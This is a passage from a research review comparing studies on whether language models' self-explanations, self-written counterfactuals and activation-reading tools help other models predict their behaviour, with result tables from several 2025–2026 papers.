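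*Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, reported a much less favourable result. Its experiments use CHIVE, a program that looks for surprising behaviour in a model's responses to ordinary prompts and investigates the cause. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out an unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

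In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain animation code containing a function, randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently led it to the wrong range.

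Each investigation yields claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. In this form of changed-input test, the simulator reads the original conversation and gives the probability that a claim is true.

Simulators did no better when they also received the explained model's own account of its behaviour. This held for both explained models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, and for five simulators ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

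The study also tried three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary prose. A sparse autoencoder lists the patterns active at each word, with a short label for each pattern. The simulator could consult a tool up to five times before answering. The table gives the results for Gemma-3-27B on 1,294 claims. The score is the chance that a simulator gives a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

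| Simulator | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any simulator's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's worse. The simulators did change their predictions in response to what they read, but the changes introduced roughly as many errors as they corrected. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, because it predicted more often that an edit would have no effect.

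The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included that link for only three of 479 true claims. In one failure, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" although the user had named no channel. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of its activations mentioned famous streamers, so the simulator wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

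The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide a secret or an odd habit. Such training leaves traces of something absent from the prompt, and an investigator can spot them. When the cause of a behaviour is already in the prompt, finding it in the activations adds little.

### Why the two results differ

The difference between the tasks is one likely reason, as *Would this change your answer?* suggests. A patient's record has around ten features, so a short explanation can mention the most important ones, and the test changes only one or two of the record's features. In an open-ended conversation, any phrase in a long prompt could have caused the answer, so the explanation often doesn't address the edit that the simulator has to judge.

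CHIVE also selects behaviour that surprised a strong language model, which leaves out many answers with obvious causes. Mayne and colleagues didn't select cases for being surprising. A model that misreads a function because of its parameter names may not be able to report this, even if it can explain its ordinary answers quite well. CHIVE's result is therefore a reason for caution about explanations of strange behaviour, the ones people most want, but weaker evidence about explanations in general.

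The baselines also differ. In the study of patient and employee records, simulators without explanations saw only which of two answers the model had chosen. CHIVE's simulators saw the model's full response, which can reveal a good deal about how the model understood the prompt, so an explanation has less to add.

The choice of simulators probably isn't the main reason, since untrained models' explanations didn't help even the weakest simulators in the CHIVE study. The choice of explained models isn't obviously the main reason either, because Qwen 3 models appear in both studies and did well in the first.

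The results with substituted explanations also reduce the conflict. Most of the gain on records came from information that another model could supply, perhaps about how language models generally weigh age or blood pressure. A strong simulator with a full response to read may not need that information. Only two to four points of the gain depended on the explained model itself, and a benefit that small could easily disappear on a harder task.

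### Highlighted sentences and written reasons

In their June 2026 study, Hong and Roth tested highlighted evidence and free-text rationales in the same way. Three small language models answered questions about encyclopedia passages. MExGen, a feature attribution method, altered parts of each passage and ranked sentences and words by how much they affected the answer. A template then turned the top-ranked item into an explanation, for example by adding "The model mainly relies on the following sentences" before a sentence. The models also wrote their own explanations, either by reasoning step by step before answering or by justifying the answer afterwards.

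The simulator, GPT-5-mini, had to predict each model's exact answer to a second question. The table gives the simulation gain in percentage points across 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
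| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, followed by whole sentences, while single words didn't help. The choice of sentence mattered, since a randomly chosen one added only 4.5 points for Llama. Fluent wording was no advantage, as the reworded evidence did much worse than the stiff template.

The test's "counterfactual" input is another question, picked at random, about the same unchanged passage. A gain therefore shows that an explanation helps predict the answer to a related question, but not that it reveals what would have changed the first answer.

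Hong and Roth say the simulator received the passage, but the prompts printed in their appendix contain only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, sentences and reasoning may have helped largely by supplying facts from the passage, which the simulator didn't have. This would explain why single words were useless, but not why adding the top word to the top sentence roughly halved the gain for Llama. That drop suggests that the simulator was also sensitive to the format.

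The advantage of sentences did not hold in two further checks. With DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator, the top sentence raised accuracy on Llama's answers by only 3.9 points, compared with 17.9 for step-by-step reasoning. Hong and Roth also trained a small student model on the explanations and tested it without them. Training on the top sentences made almost no difference, while step-by-step reasoning improved the student's results by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral.

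The earlier comparison, in which Llama's reasoning also helped predict the other two models' answers, mixed models with different baselines. A fairer comparison has the simulator predict the same model's answers each time and changes only whose reasoning it reads. For Llama's answers, Llama's own reasoning gave a gain of 24.0 points, Qwen's 22.8 and Mistral's 19.0. Across all three models, a model's own reasoning gave on average about two points more than another model's, out of a gain of over 20. That share is smaller than the earlier comparison suggested and close to the share that Mayne and colleagues found on records.

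### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

A user can also ask a language model what would have to change in the input for it to answer differently, and the model can write the edited input itself. This is an editing test in which the explained model acts as its own simulator. Anyone can check the result by giving the model the edited input in a new conversation.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) credits Madsen, Chandar and Reddy with introducing these self-written counterfactuals in 2024. It cites later work by Randl and colleagues and by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues as showing that the edits usually work.

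The rate described above as "usually" varies widely. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven models on six datasets, giving each model a target answer. The table shows results for four of the larger models. "Changed" is the edit distance as a share of the longer text's length, averaged over successful edits.

| Model | Film reviews: success | Film reviews: changed | Income: success | Income: changed | Maths: success |
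|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 42% | 67% | 9% | 13% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98% | 48% | 53% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99% | 72% | 100% | 14% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92% | 49% | 34% | 12% | 3% |

The models nearly always reversed the sentiment of a one-sentence film review, but they replaced around half of the sentence or more. When the task was to predict whether a described person earned over $50,000, they made small edits that often failed to change the prediction.

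The maths problems are a harder test, because the new answer has to be one particular number. The models also had to answer without showing their working, so some failures are arithmetic errors rather than failures of self-knowledge. In one example, a Llama model had to revise a problem about a box of sweets so that its answer would be 25. It changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When it tried to solve the revised problem, it answered 26.

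On maths problems, Mistral's success rate rose from 0% to 86% and Gemma's from 6% to 85% when the model answered the revised problem in the same conversation, where it could still see the target answer. The models were probably repeating that answer. A model's own counterfactual therefore needs checking in a new conversation.

### Edits that overshoot or fall short

It is hard to check whether an edit to ordinary text is minimal, because nobody can list all the possible edits. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues used inputs simple enough to list in full. One task was to predict whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers asked each model about all 1,600 possible houses, so they could find the smallest edit to a house that would change the model's answer. Two similar tasks concerned income and heart disease.

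An edit's distance was the change in each feature divided by that feature's range, averaged over all the features. Bedrooms ran from one to five, so going from three to five covers half the range. If none of the other three features changes, the distance is 0.5/4 = 0.125. The *excess distance* is how much further a successful edit went than the nearest one that would have worked.

When simply asked for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 always gave one that changed its own answer. But the average excess distance was 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. In 46% of the cases where it had to make a house expensive enough, it chose the largest one available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. This counterfactual is valid, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about the point at which the model's answer changes.

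When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only around 40% of o3's edits succeeded, but those that did were almost minimal, with excess distances of 0.01 to 0.02. The other six models showed the same trade-off. On income, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Even with this instruction, the models found the nearest counterfactual only 15% of the time on average.

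To find out why the edits failed, the researchers examined 30 samples of reasoning by a DeepSeek model. They found no attempt to work out how the model itself would answer the edited question, and the reasoning often referred to some other model's decision boundary. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. The researchers ruled out unstable answers as the cause because, when they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama-3.3-70B, 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording. They also ruled out errors in calculating distance, at least for the reasoning models, which picked the closest of four houses in 98% to 100% of trials.

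These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The remedy available to MiCE would also work here. If a model could test its edits on a fresh copy of itself and revise them based on the answers, it wouldn't need to know its decision boundary in advance.

### Training models to explain themselves

The training method of Hase and Potts, which rewards reasoning that lets a simulator predict the model's answers, worked best on planted cues. They scored how well the simulator detected a cue's influence by

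$$\sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers detected} \times \text{share of other answers correctly cleared}}$$

A simulator that never detects influence scores 0, even if cues rarely change the answer. Training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. Describing the test to Qwen3-235B also made its reasoning more informative, but training improved the score by another 25 points.

The improvement carried over to new cues and new subjects. On cues that training had not included, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 35% to 70%. After training on cues in general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-20b improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets, including medical questions. But for cues against an answer, such as a fake comment marking an option as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%.

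Overall gains were small on freely written variations, but the amount that the reasoning itself added to the simulator's accuracy rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 on a set of questions about justice. There was no improvement on general-knowledge questions. A model can pass the cue test by learning to mention one conspicuous kind of influence, but its reasoning helps with freely written variations only if it conveys how the model would handle questions that differ in many ways.

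*Would this change your answer?* trains Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on a wider range of behaviour, with more than 36,000 claims for each model. On new investigations, both models came close to the accuracy that Claude Opus 4.8 reached by reading the same conversations.

The models improved unevenly on planted cues. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered that removing a cue would change its answer, whether or not this was true. On moral questions where the user had stated an opinion, training cut its false alarm rate from 100% to 9%, and it still detected 82% of the real effects. On general-knowledge questions, its false alarm rate was still 53% after training. Qwen3.5-397B had the opposite problem, detecting only 11% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer, even after training.

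Training on full written explanations generalised less well. When asked why it had given an answer, the larger model became more accurate at reporting whether a planted cue had affected that answer, improving from 59% to 68%. The smaller model didn't improve, and began to attribute its answers to the cue in most cases, including those where the cue had made no difference.

In the study's test for self-knowledge, after the same training, neither Qwen3-8B nor Llama-3.1-8B predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-written explanations, but they compared models without this training that had no record of one another's behaviour. With enough such records, a separate model may be able to predict a language model's behaviour as well as that model can.
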